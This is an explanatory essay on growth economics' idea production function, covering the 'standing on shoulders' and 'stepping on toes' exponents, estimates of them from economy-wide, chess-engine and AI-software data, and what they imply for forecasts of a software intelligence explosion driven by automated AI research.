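# Standing on shoulders and stepping on toes: two effects on the pace of research, and what they imply for AI that does AI research

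## The two effects and the equation that contains them

Growth economics studies why living standards rise over decades and centuries. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) reports that income per person in the United States rose from about $1,800 in 1850 to $33,000 in the early 2000s. Economists in this field trace much of that rise to new ideas, such as the light bulb, penicillin and the transistor. They describe how fast such ideas arrive with an idea production function, an equation that relates research effort to technological progress. One of its two most important numbers describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The other describes how much effort is wasted when many researchers work at the same time. Economists built the equation for human researchers, to replace an earlier version that did not fit twentieth-century data. Forecasters such as Tom Davidson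 and the research institute Epoch AI now use it with AI systems in the researchers' place.

### Ideas as goods that many can use at once

Only one person can drive a given car at a time, but any number of factories can make computer chips from the same design. The design is nonrival, which means that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. In Jones's thought experiment, a company doubles its output of chips by building a second factory identical to the first, with the same materials and equally skilled workers, but it does not need a second design. Doubling the factories, materials and workers is therefore enough to double output, and if the company also gets a better design, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

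So income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. Doubling the number of workers who share a fixed set of machines leaves each with half as much machinery, but each can still use all of a shared design. More people looking for ideas can therefore make everyone richer, which is why the number of researchers is so prominent in the theory.

### The prediction that failed

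Paul Romer, who later shared a Nobel Prize for this work, published the most influential early model in 1990. In its simplest form, its idea production function is

dA/dt = δ · R · A

Here A is the technology level, dA/dt is how much A rises per year, R is the research input (for now, the number of researchers), and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ · R. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles the growth rate, and if their number keeps rising, the growth rate does too.

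Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. By Romer's equation, that should have raised a growth rate of 2% a year to 10%, but it did not. Jones showed the same mismatch in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002). The share of American workers doing R&D tripled between 1950 and 1993, while growth in income per person had been stable for about 125 years. Other growth theorists took the objection seriously. In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young credits Jones with it and offers a model that avoids the prediction.

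Jones's repair appeared in a 1995 paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the abstract, which Jones reprints in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he presents it as a modified version of Romer's model that is consistent with the evidence. The modification consists of two exponents:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

Romer's equation is the special case in which λ and φ both equal 1. The same equation appears in the economics literature with other letters. Jones, for instance, later wrote ν for δ, and measured research input by the researchers' human capital (their number adjusted for education) instead of by a head count.

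### φ, the effect of past ideas

When φ is above zero, a fixed number of researchers adds more to A each year as A rises, which is the standing on shoulders effect. For example, a biologist who can read a genome can answer more questions in a year than one who cannot. When φ is below zero, the same researchers add less each year as A rises, because their predecessors found the easiest ideas first. This effect is called fishing out, and Jones compares it to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Both effects can operate in one field, and φ is the net result. At φ = 0 they cancel, and a fixed team adds the same absolute amount every year however advanced the technology is.

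When φ = 1, the standing-on-shoulders effect is strong enough for a fixed team to produce a constant percentage gain forever, which is Romer's case. If φ were above 1, growth would keep accelerating even with a fixed team. Jones assumes φ is below 1 because otherwise growth would never settle at a steady rate while the number of researchers was increasing.

It is often easier to work with β = 1 − φ, because β describes percentage gains. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate g:

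g = δ · R^λ / A^β

With R fixed, any β above zero makes g fall as A rises. This means only that each further *percentage* gain takes more work, and a percentage gain is a larger absolute gain when A is larger. If β = 0.25, for example, then after technology has doubled, the same researchers add 1.68 times as much to A each year as they did before. But the base is twice as large, so the growth rate is 84% of what it was. Growth has slowed even though the researchers are standing on shoulders, so the slowdown is not a sign of fishing out, though people often take it as one.

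| β | φ | Net effect of past ideas | Yearly addition to A by the same researchers, after A doubles | Their growth rate, after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Romer's case | 2 times as large | unchanged |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | standing on shoulders | 1.68 times as large | 84% of before |
| 1 | 0 | neither | unchanged | 50% of before |
| 2.4 | −1.4 | fishing out | 38% of before | 19% of before |

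The dividing line between standing on shoulders and fishing out is therefore at β = 1, not at β = 0. In *Are ideas being fished out?*, Klüppel and Knott place American firms on the standing-on-shoulders side, though most of the debate over φ is about whole economies and technologies.

Which side of the line a field falls on also depends on how one measures A. In Jones's simple model, output per worker is A raised to some power, so the number of ideas and productivity need not grow at the same rate. Suppose productivity is proportional to the cube root of the number of ideas, and a study finds β = 2.4 for productivity. The same history gives β = 0.8 for the number of ideas. The first figure suggests fishing out, and the second suggests mild standing on shoulders. A forecaster who takes β from a study of one measure and uses it in a model of another will be wrong, possibly by a large factor.

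### λ, the effect of working at the same time

The exponent λ determines how much progress increases when more people do research at once, with the technology level held fixed. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, while at λ = 0, extra researchers add nothing. At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 1.68, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 5.6. In that case, one more researcher adds only three quarters of what the average researcher contributes.

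The name for this loss comes from a debate about whether companies do too much or too little research. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997) proposed "stepping on toes" for the duplication that a λ below 1 represents, alongside "standing on shoulders" for a positive φ. The paper treats the duplication as a form of congestion. A company deciding whether to hire another researcher expects that person to be about as productive as the average one. It does not count the work that the newcomer makes redundant elsewhere, so the stepping-on-toes effect leads companies to do too much research. The standing-on-shoulders effect leads them to do too little, because a company cannot charge future researchers for building on its discoveries. Jones and Williams concluded that standing on shoulders and other spillovers outweigh the duplication by a wide margin, and that the best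 level of R&D spending was at least four times the actual level.

*Too Much of a Good Thing?*, a later paper by Jones and Williams (1999), is more specific about where the duplication comes from. Some of it is deliberate, as in a patent race, where several firms run parallel research programs and each hopes to patent the result first. The firms might all be trying to build a more powerful computer chip, for example. Duplication can also be accidental, as when two researchers who don't know of each other find the same improvement in inkjet printing. Better communication would prevent some of the accidents but would do little about the races, since the firms in a race already know about one another. This suggests that λ partly reflects how a society organises its research, and there is no obvious reason why it should be the same for two very different research systems.

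### Steady growth, with numbers

Suppose the research input grows at a constant rate n. In the formula for g above, growth stays constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. The top, R^λ, grows at λn. The bottom, A^β, grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn / β

The economy also tends towards this rate. If technology grows faster than λn/β, A^β grows faster than R^λ and technological growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than λn/β, its growth speeds up.

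Neither δ nor the number of researchers appears in the result. Only the *growth* of research input matters in the long run, and since researchers are people, that ultimately means population growth. The economists Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus derived this link in the 1960s. According to Jones, Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result" and did not quite know how seriously to take it. It is now the core of semi-endogenous growth theory, and Jones still bases his account of growth on it in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022).

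When economists fit the equation to the whole American economy, they get about λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With those values, if research input grows at 4% a year, the steady growth rate of technology is 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. At that rate, technology doubles in about 55 years.

If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 4% a year, technological progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 1.68, to 2.1% a year. Because technology is advancing faster, further gains get harder sooner, and half of the extra growth is gone after about 16 years. Growth eventually returns to 1.25% a year, with technology about 24% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. A one-off increase in research therefore permanently raises the level of technology but not its growth rate.

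With β = 2.4, keeping growth at 1.25% after technology has doubled takes about nine times as many researchers as before (2 to the power 2.4/0.75, or 9.2). If the number of researchers grows at 4% a year, it increases by that much over the 55 years technology takes to double. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but its growth rate would halve within about 33 years and continue to fall.

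A real economy can grow faster than its steady rate for a long time if research keeps taking a larger share of the workforce. Jones interprets postwar American growth this way. He attributes 50% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 to rising research intensity around the world, 30% to rising education, and only 10 to 20% to population growth. The share of workers in research cannot exceed 100%, so on this view growth must eventually slow unless something other than population growth adds researchers.

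### r, and why the two effects are separate

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research and written r. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. In the example r is 0.31, so doubling technology takes 3.2 doublings of cumulative research input, the same ninefold increase as before. This definition is exact only when research input grows at a steady rate. If a fixed team works for longer, the stepping-on-toes effect does not increase, and each doubling of the team's total effort doubles technology 1/β times, which is slightly more than r.

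Research can get harder through either effect, but the two depend on different things. φ concerns the stock of ideas that people have already found, and λ the number of people working now. If half the researchers stopped work, duplication would fall immediately, but the ideas already found would still have the same effect on how hard it is to find new ones. Suppose one group of 100 researchers works for ten years and another of 1,000 works for one. Both groups put in 1,000 years of labour and start from the same stock of ideas. With λ = 0.75, the larger group makes only 56% as much progress, at least if A changes little over the period, and the shortfall is due entirely to λ.

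Two forecasters can therefore agree on r and still disagree about the effect of a sudden change in the number of researchers. The pairs λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and λ = 1, β = 3.2 give the same r and the same steady growth of 1.25% a year. But doubling the researchers overnight multiplies the speed of progress by 1.68 with the first pair and by 2 with the second. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate halves in 33 years with the first pair and in 25 with the second.

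## Estimating the two effects from records of research and progress

To estimate the two effects in a field, researchers need records of its technology, A, and of the research effort behind it, R. They usually start with a measure of A. For a whole economy, this is normally total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of labour and machinery does not explain. For AI software, it is normally how little computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers then pick a measure of R, such as the number of scientists, and divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R.

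In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimate r = λ/β by dividing the growth rate of TFP, g, by the growth rate of research input, n. They call this the naive method. It relies on steady growth, where g = λn/β, so g/n = r. In the United States between 1948 and 2014, TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives an estimate of 1.41/5.15, or 0.27.

### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

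The formula for steady growth contains λ and β only as a ratio, so any pair of exponents with the right ratio fits a steady record equally well. Another fifty years of steady growth would not show which pair is correct. For example, if the ratio r = λ/β is 0.27, then λ = 1 with β = 3.7 and λ = 0.5 with β = 1.85 both fit the record perfectly.

A sudden change in the number of researchers would make it possible to estimate the two effects separately. Suppose a field doubles its researchers within a year, and its growth rate jumps from 10% to 15%. Technology has hardly changed in that time, so the jump is due to the added researchers, and λ must be about 0.58. If the number of researchers then stays level and growth falls to 7.5% by the time technology has doubled, β must be 1. The reason for the change also matters. If funders doubled the field because a breakthrough had made it look promising,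 growth might have risen anyway, and the estimate of λ would be too high.

Real records contain few clean breaks. In the American data, the correlation between research input and TFP is 0.974, close to the maximum of 1. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are equivalent to about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. That is barely enough to estimate the three unknowns in the idea production function (λ, β and δ), even if the data contain no noise.

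The choice of scale for A adds to the problem because, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the technology level of AI has no natural units. Growth data therefore determine the exponents only jointly. They do give a direct estimate of how fast research effort expands the supply of automated research labour, and Tadepalli puts this return at about 1.07.

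### The evidence for whole economies

The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. Across industries, products and firms, they find that research effort rises substantially and research productivity falls sharply. For the American economy as a whole, they assume λ = 1 and get β = 3.1, so r is 0.32.

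A later revision lowered the economy-wide β to 2.4. The effect on r depends on λ. If λ is still 1, r rises to 0.42. If λ is 0.75, as in the worked examples above, r is 0.31, almost the same as before. Multiplying the original 3.1 by 0.75 gives 2.3, so a different assumption about stepping on toes could explain most of the drop in β. A calculation that uses either value of β should therefore also use the λ that goes with it.

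Their most famous example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Bloom and colleagues report that keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about twenty times in four decades, while research input doubled just over four times. That makes r nearly 5 and, with λ = 1, β about 0.2, which is well on the standing-on-shoulders side of the line and far from severe fishing out. Each percentage gain in chip density got harder, but much more slowly than each percentage gain in economy-wide productivity.

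The economy-wide figure is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the same American data, allowing for random fluctuations in TFP. Their best estimates were λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.5, so both are very imprecise. The ratio of λ to β was about 0.25. They also could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on growth. Hardly anyone believes that, and failing to rule it out with noisy data is not evidence for it. But it does mean that an r of about 0.3 depends on having chosen the right measure of research, and the measure here is rough. Bloom and colleagues divide national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, although a graduate in 1949 was a very different kind of worker from a graduate in 2015.

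Two meta-analyses pool the published estimates. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) covers the effect of past ideas, and *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2018) covers the effect of adding research input. According to Erdil and colleagues' summary, returns to the stock of ideas diminish only weakly, which suggests a φ somewhat below 1, while returns to research input diminish fairly strongly, which puts λ well below 1.

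A φ just below 1 is far above the −2.1 that corresponds to β = 3.1. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of A, since many of the pooled studies count patents instead of measuring productivity. Patent counts also change when patent law changes, even if research has not increased or improved. Sequeira and Neves describe the results in this literature as heterogeneous, and an average over studies that measure different things is a weak basis for forecasting any one of those things.

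### A rival theory in which φ stays at 1

In *The Production of Knowledge*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis on past ideas, Neves and Sequeira (2017) explain that economists care so much about φ because its value decides between semi-endogenous theory and a rival, Schumpeterian theory. The rival keeps Romer's assumption that φ equals 1, but applies it to each product separately. In this theory, as in Young's model, a larger population also develops more products, which spreads the extra researchers more thinly, so growth has not accelerated.

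If research input grows more slowly, semi-endogenous theory predicts that productivity growth will eventually slow too, while Schumpeterian theory predicts no slowdown as long as research keeps its share of the economy. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested these predictions against American data. From the early 1950s, the growth rate of the number of scientists and engineers in R&D fell by more than two-thirds, but TFP growth did not fall dramatically. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000. When they used each theory to forecast productivity in years they had held back, the semi-endogenous forecasts repeatedly showed a slowdown that did not happen.

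A defender of semi-endogenous theory can answer that the slowdown is just late. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that growth takes longer to settle the closer φ is to 1. But with β = 2.4, half of the extra growth in the earlier example disappeared within 16 years, so someone who believes β is that large cannot also expect the adjustment to take most of a century.

Bloom and colleagues' work on individual products is a better reply. If new products absorb all the extra researchers, the effort behind any one product should not have to grow, yet for computer chips it grew 18-fold. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Phil Trammell doubts that this evidence is conclusive. Philippe Aghion and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that entrepreneurs may drop a product once it becomes hard to improve and replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement. Progress would then get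 harder on each product but not in the economy as a whole.

Trammell has a different objection to the rival theory. In almost all of its models, a country that quickly cut its range of products could produce unlimited output in as short a time as it liked, because its researchers would crowd into the remaining products and improve them explosively fast. Any country, or even a large firm, could have tried a mild version of this, and it is hard to believe that everyone has missed it. Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher.

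The dispute matters less for a forecast of AI software than for a forecast of GDP. AI software is closer to a single product, like the computer chip, and both sides can accept that single products get harder to improve. A forecaster needs the β and λ of that one technology.

### Chess, the software with the best record

Erdil and colleagues estimated the exponents most carefully for Stockfish, a free chess program that contributors have updated frequently since 2013. They measured A by converting gains in playing strength into savings in computing power, so that A doubles when Stockfish plays equally well on half the computation. This gave them 255 observations of A. They measured R by counting the tests that contributors ran each day on the project's shared testing platform.

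The number of tests rose and fell widely while the program kept improving, so here the authors could estimate the exponents separately. The estimates are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07, and r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. These estimates imply both strong stepping on toes and strong standing on shoulders. The authors could also reject λ = 0, which they could not do for the American economy.

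On the same record, software efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate of 0.83. The naive method assumes that growth has already settled at its steady rate. Under the careful estimate, with testing growing at 23% a year, the steady rate would be about 19%, so Stockfish was improving far faster than it could have sustained in the long run.

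The estimate has its own weaknesses. The λ of 0.39 describes what happens when a project runs more tests at once, and having ten times as many programmers might have a different effect. Contributors may also have run more tests when the program seemed close to a large improvement, as perhaps in 2020, when it adopted a small neural network and improved abruptly. Finally, an r of 0.83 is not statistically distinguishable from 1, the value at which progress goes from fading to accelerating in the simplest models of automated research.

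### Counting authors and papers

No daily record exists for most kinds of software, so Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years for each of four other fields. In computer vision, for example, the computing power needed for a given performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Erdil and colleagues compared these averages with the number of people who had published on each subject. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made similar estimates from the number of papers, and included language models. The table gives the central estimates of r, with 90% intervals in brackets.

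| Field | Erdil and colleagues, counting authors | Ho and Whitfill, counting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38 to 2.71) |
| Language models | – | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | – |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | – |

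Nearly all the intervals include 1. Only those for language models and logic solvers are entirely above it, and even those intervals are valid only if the equation is right and publications track research effort.

The same calculations produce separate values for λ and β. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average Ho and Whitfill's values over their three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken literally, this λ means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, whereas stepping on toes would make the factor less than 2.

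There is little reason to believe that λ is above 1. A single average growth rate cannot separate two exponents, and Ho and Whitfill list the lack of finer measurements among the main flaws in their data. The statistical method still gives a value for each exponent because it starts from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. Erdil and colleagues used the same broad prior for λ and β, centred on 1. When the data imply that r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, the method fits them partly by raising λ and partly by lowering β. For computer vision this gives λ = 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02. The field with the highest r, logic solvers, also has the highest λ, at 2.14. The estimates of λ above 1 therefore mostly reflect a high r and the choice of prior, and they are compatible with severe duplication.

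The estimate of r is more reliable, but it depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. For example, language models use residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers and owe much to research on computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves that research out. The omission would not affect the estimate if every contributing field had grown at the same rate. If the neighbouring fields grew more slowly, the true research input grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher than the estimate. Including too many unrelated papers can make the estimate either too high or too low.

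### Counting staff and computing power

Ho and Whitfill also tried an approach that does not rely on publications. They took research input to be a combination of staff and computing power at one company, OpenAI, from late 2022. Its spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, which means that it multiplied by about 3.7 annually. Its staff grew at 0.85, or by a factor of 2.3. To combine the two, they weighted each by its share of research spending, which is the correct weight if markets are competitive, and they guessed that computing takes about two thirds. For software they used a continuous rate of 1.1, a threefold improvement each year. The estimate is then

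r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This value of r includes computing power as an input, so it applies to a company whose staff and computing power both grow. It would be lower if experiment compute stayed fixed.

The guess about spending shares barely affects r. Ho and Whitfill thought computing's share could be anywhere from 59% to 75%, and over that range r only varies between 0.99 and 0.93. The rate of software progress matters far more. In a later review of the evidence, Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In the same formula, tenfold gives an r of 2.0, and the ends of the interval give 0.6 and 3.4. The calculation also leaves out what OpenAI learned from outside researchers, and it assumes steady growth, an assumption that failed badly for chess.

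A faster rate of software progress would not necessarily mean a higher r, because computing power grew at the same time and some software improvements help more on bigger machines. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power for the same result in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. A company that adopts the transformer and then buys more chips will therefore record rapid software progress for years without any new ideas. An estimate that attributes this progress to researchers rather than to the added chips makes r too high. Better training data may account for much of the remaining progress. Researchers can improve data without larger machines, so this part could continue if the supply of chips stopped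 growing.

### Adjusting r for a future without human researchers

All of these estimates describe a period when people did the research and computing power grew quickly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, adjusts the computer vision estimate in five steps to get a value for a time when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

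| Step | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 | data, though only one average growth rate |
| Better software also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | judgment, guided by some data |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 | judgment |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | judgment |
| No larger machines on which to find new ideas | 1.7 | ratio of two measured rates |
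| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 | judgment |

The step from 1.4 to 2.8 has the largest effect. A developer can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model, and Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the number of AI researchers this is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden use 2. Using 1.7 instead would end the chain at about 1.0, and using 2.5 would end it at 1.5.

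The step from 3 to 1.7 has the best support. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months. The nine-month figure behind the starting value includes improvements that researchers found only because they had ever larger machines to experiment on. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 removes their contribution. This is a reasonable correction for the effect that the transformer experiment shows, although it applies a ratio from image recognition to all AI software.

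For the last step, Davidson and Houlden guess that software can improve by a factor of about ten billion before it reaches its limits, and that r falls to zero in equal steps as it does. They subtract 0.5 for the progress they expect by 2030. Nobody has measured how far software is from its limits or how r changes as software approaches them.

The result depends on the starting estimate as well as the adjustments. Forethought calls the computer vision estimate the best evidence available, but Erdil and colleagues regard chess as the software field with the best data. The same adjustments applied to the chess estimate of 0.83 would give about 0.7. Davidson and Houlden allow for errors of this size by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6 around their central estimate of 1.2. For stepping on toes, they use a λ of 0.6, which is between the 0.39 from chess and the 1.40 from counts of papers.

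## Putting the numbers into a model of automated AI research

In the examples so far, the number of researchers grew for reasons outside the idea production function, such as population growth. If AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers depends on the technology itself. Suppose a company runs its AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. When it finds an algorithm that halves the computing power each of them needs, it can run twice as many. Research input is then proportional to the technology level, or R = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

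g = δ · (kA)^λ / A^β = c · A^(λ − β)

Here c combines the constants. As A rises, the number of researchers grows, which raises the growth rate through λ, but further gains get harder, which lowers it through β. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, so r = λ/β must be above 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this argument to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and explain it with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes three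 times as many papers as the last but only doubles the workforce. If each doubling took 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings would take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and so on. The example has no stepping on toes, so λ is 1, and r is 0.63 when the number of papers triples with each doubling and 1.71 when it rises by half.

In the accelerating version, the doubling times add up to eight months, after which efficiency would be infinite. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same condition and calls this kind of growth hyperbolic. No real technology becomes infinitely good, so r must eventually fall below 1. If r is above 1 today, progress would therefore start to accelerate, but a forecaster cannot tell from today's r how long the acceleration would last.

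Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold within a year. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4 if computing power keeps growing, and between 0.5 and 2 if it stops.

The assumption that R is proportional to A is safest when A measures how efficiently AI systems run, but most estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train them. Chan and colleagues keep R = kA for training by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Davidson and Houlden also estimated r by counting only gains in running efficiency. A fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a system by a factor of only two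 to four, which lowers their starting value of r from 1.4 to about 1. Including techniques that make trained systems run more efficiently then brings r to between 1 and 2.

In an earlier takeoff model, from 2023, Davidson set λ at 0.7 and estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips. With λ at 0.7, an r of 5 implies a φ of 0.86, which is a strong standing-on-shoulders effect. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model's main forecast is that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) has similar equations for hardware and software research, but users can change the returns to research, so a GATE forecast is hard to judge without knowing which values its user chose.

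### The same r with a different λ

The exponent in the growth formula, λ − β, equals λ(1 − 1/r). Whether it is positive depends only on r, but its size also depends on λ. Two forecasters who agree that r is above 1 can therefore disagree widely about how fast progress will accelerate.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. After about 8.5 doublings, which would take about 17 months, growth would be ten times as fast, bringing as much progress in five weeks as a year does now.

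They do not work out what happens with a lower λ, but this is easy to calculate from their formula. In the table below, only the row with λ = 1.40 is their projection. The other rows use the same r of 1.39 and the same first doubling time.

| λ | β | Doublings until growth is ten times as fast | Total improvement in software by then | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 8.5 | about 370-fold | 17 months |
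| 1.00 | 0.72 | 12 | about 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 20 | about a million-fold | 37 months |

Since there is little reason to believe λ is above 1, 17 months is probably too short even if r is right. With λ = 0.6, the same acceleration takes more than twice as long. It also might not happen at all, because it requires software to improve a million-fold while r stays at 1.39, and a million-fold is the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for how much software can still improve.

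### More researchers or faster researchers

The projection in the table starts at today's pace of progress, but full automation would probably also bring a sudden jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

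The size of the jump depends on λ and on how much research needs experiments as well as thought. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They assume that labour accounts for half of software progress and experiment compute for the other half, so the labour share α is 0.5. For λ they use 0.6. The two changes then have different effects:

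- 30 times as many researchers multiply progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 30^0.3, or 2.8.
- Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Together they multiply progress by 15. If the company instead ran 900 times as many researchers at human speed, progress would be only 900^0.3, or 7.7, times as fast. Adding researchers helps less than speeding them up because the added researchers may duplicate one another's work. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, so making them think 30 times as fast speeds up progress by less than 30 times.

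Checking this example against the original reveals two problems. The published exponent for the number of researchers is α^λ, but the stated result of 2.8 is correct only for α × λ. More importantly, the model's main equation applies λ to all research input, including thinking speed and experiment compute. With that equation, the jump is 7.7 however the company divides the 900-fold increase between number and speed. Both versions also assume that λ is the same whether labour doubles or grows 900-fold, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes.

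Besides this calculation, Davidson and Houlden used surveys of AI researchers, whose answers implied speed-ups of between 10 and 28 times. They chose a lower central value of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems will probably have found some of the easy improvements before full automation. Finally, they ran many simulations with different values for the jump, the strength of stepping on toes, the distance to the limits of software, and r.

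In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. AI progress includes the usual contribution from more computing power, which is assumed to be half of the total. Software alone therefore had to make six years of its normal progress in one year to count as three years of AI progress. Training each new system from scratch hardly changed the results, because developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training.

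These results depend surprisingly little on the feedback loop. Suppose that software progress jumps once to a faster pace and stays there. Six years of software progress then happen in one year if the jump is at least sixfold, and 60% of the range that Davidson and Houlden use for the jump is above that. Ten years of AI progress in one year would require a 20-fold jump, and 17% of the range is above that. Their full model gives 57% and 18% before rounding. The loop matters more for short bursts. Their model gives a 41% chance of three years of progress within four months, while the jump alone would give 21%. A forecaster who mainly wants to know how much progress happens in the first year should therefore give the size of the jump, which depends on λ, at least as much attention as whether r is above 1.

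### When computing power stops growing

The estimates of r come from a period when experiment compute was growing, but in a software intelligence explosion compute stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill correct for this using the labour share of one third from their OpenAI estimate. With that share, doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises research input by only 26%. Doubling research input takes three doublings of labour, so r falls to a third of its value. Their estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, and all of their estimates end up below 1.

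The 17-month projection uses the same estimates without this correction, because Chan and colleagues leave limits on computing power out of the calculation. With the correction, the effective λ falls from 1.40 to 0.47, and progress slows instead of speeding up. The first doubling still takes 4.5 months, but the next two take 6.6 and 9.6 months.

Davidson and Houlden correct for the same problem but reduce r only from 4 to 3. Their own labour share of one half would reduce it to 2 if labour and computing power had grown equally fast, and their chain of adjustments would then end at about 0.8 instead of 1.2. They defend the smaller correction by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Training runs grew along with the supply of chips, so companies could not run more of these experiments even in the past. If that is right, the historical estimates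 of r already reflect the scarcity of the most important experiments.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Both corrections assume that more labour always helps, although less and less. But if some experiments are indispensable, adding researchers cannot push progress past a maximum speed. Economists distinguish these cases by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for a lack of computing power, and an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, computing power sets a ceiling on research input. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers would also have been enough for an explosion.

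*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58. This suggests that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

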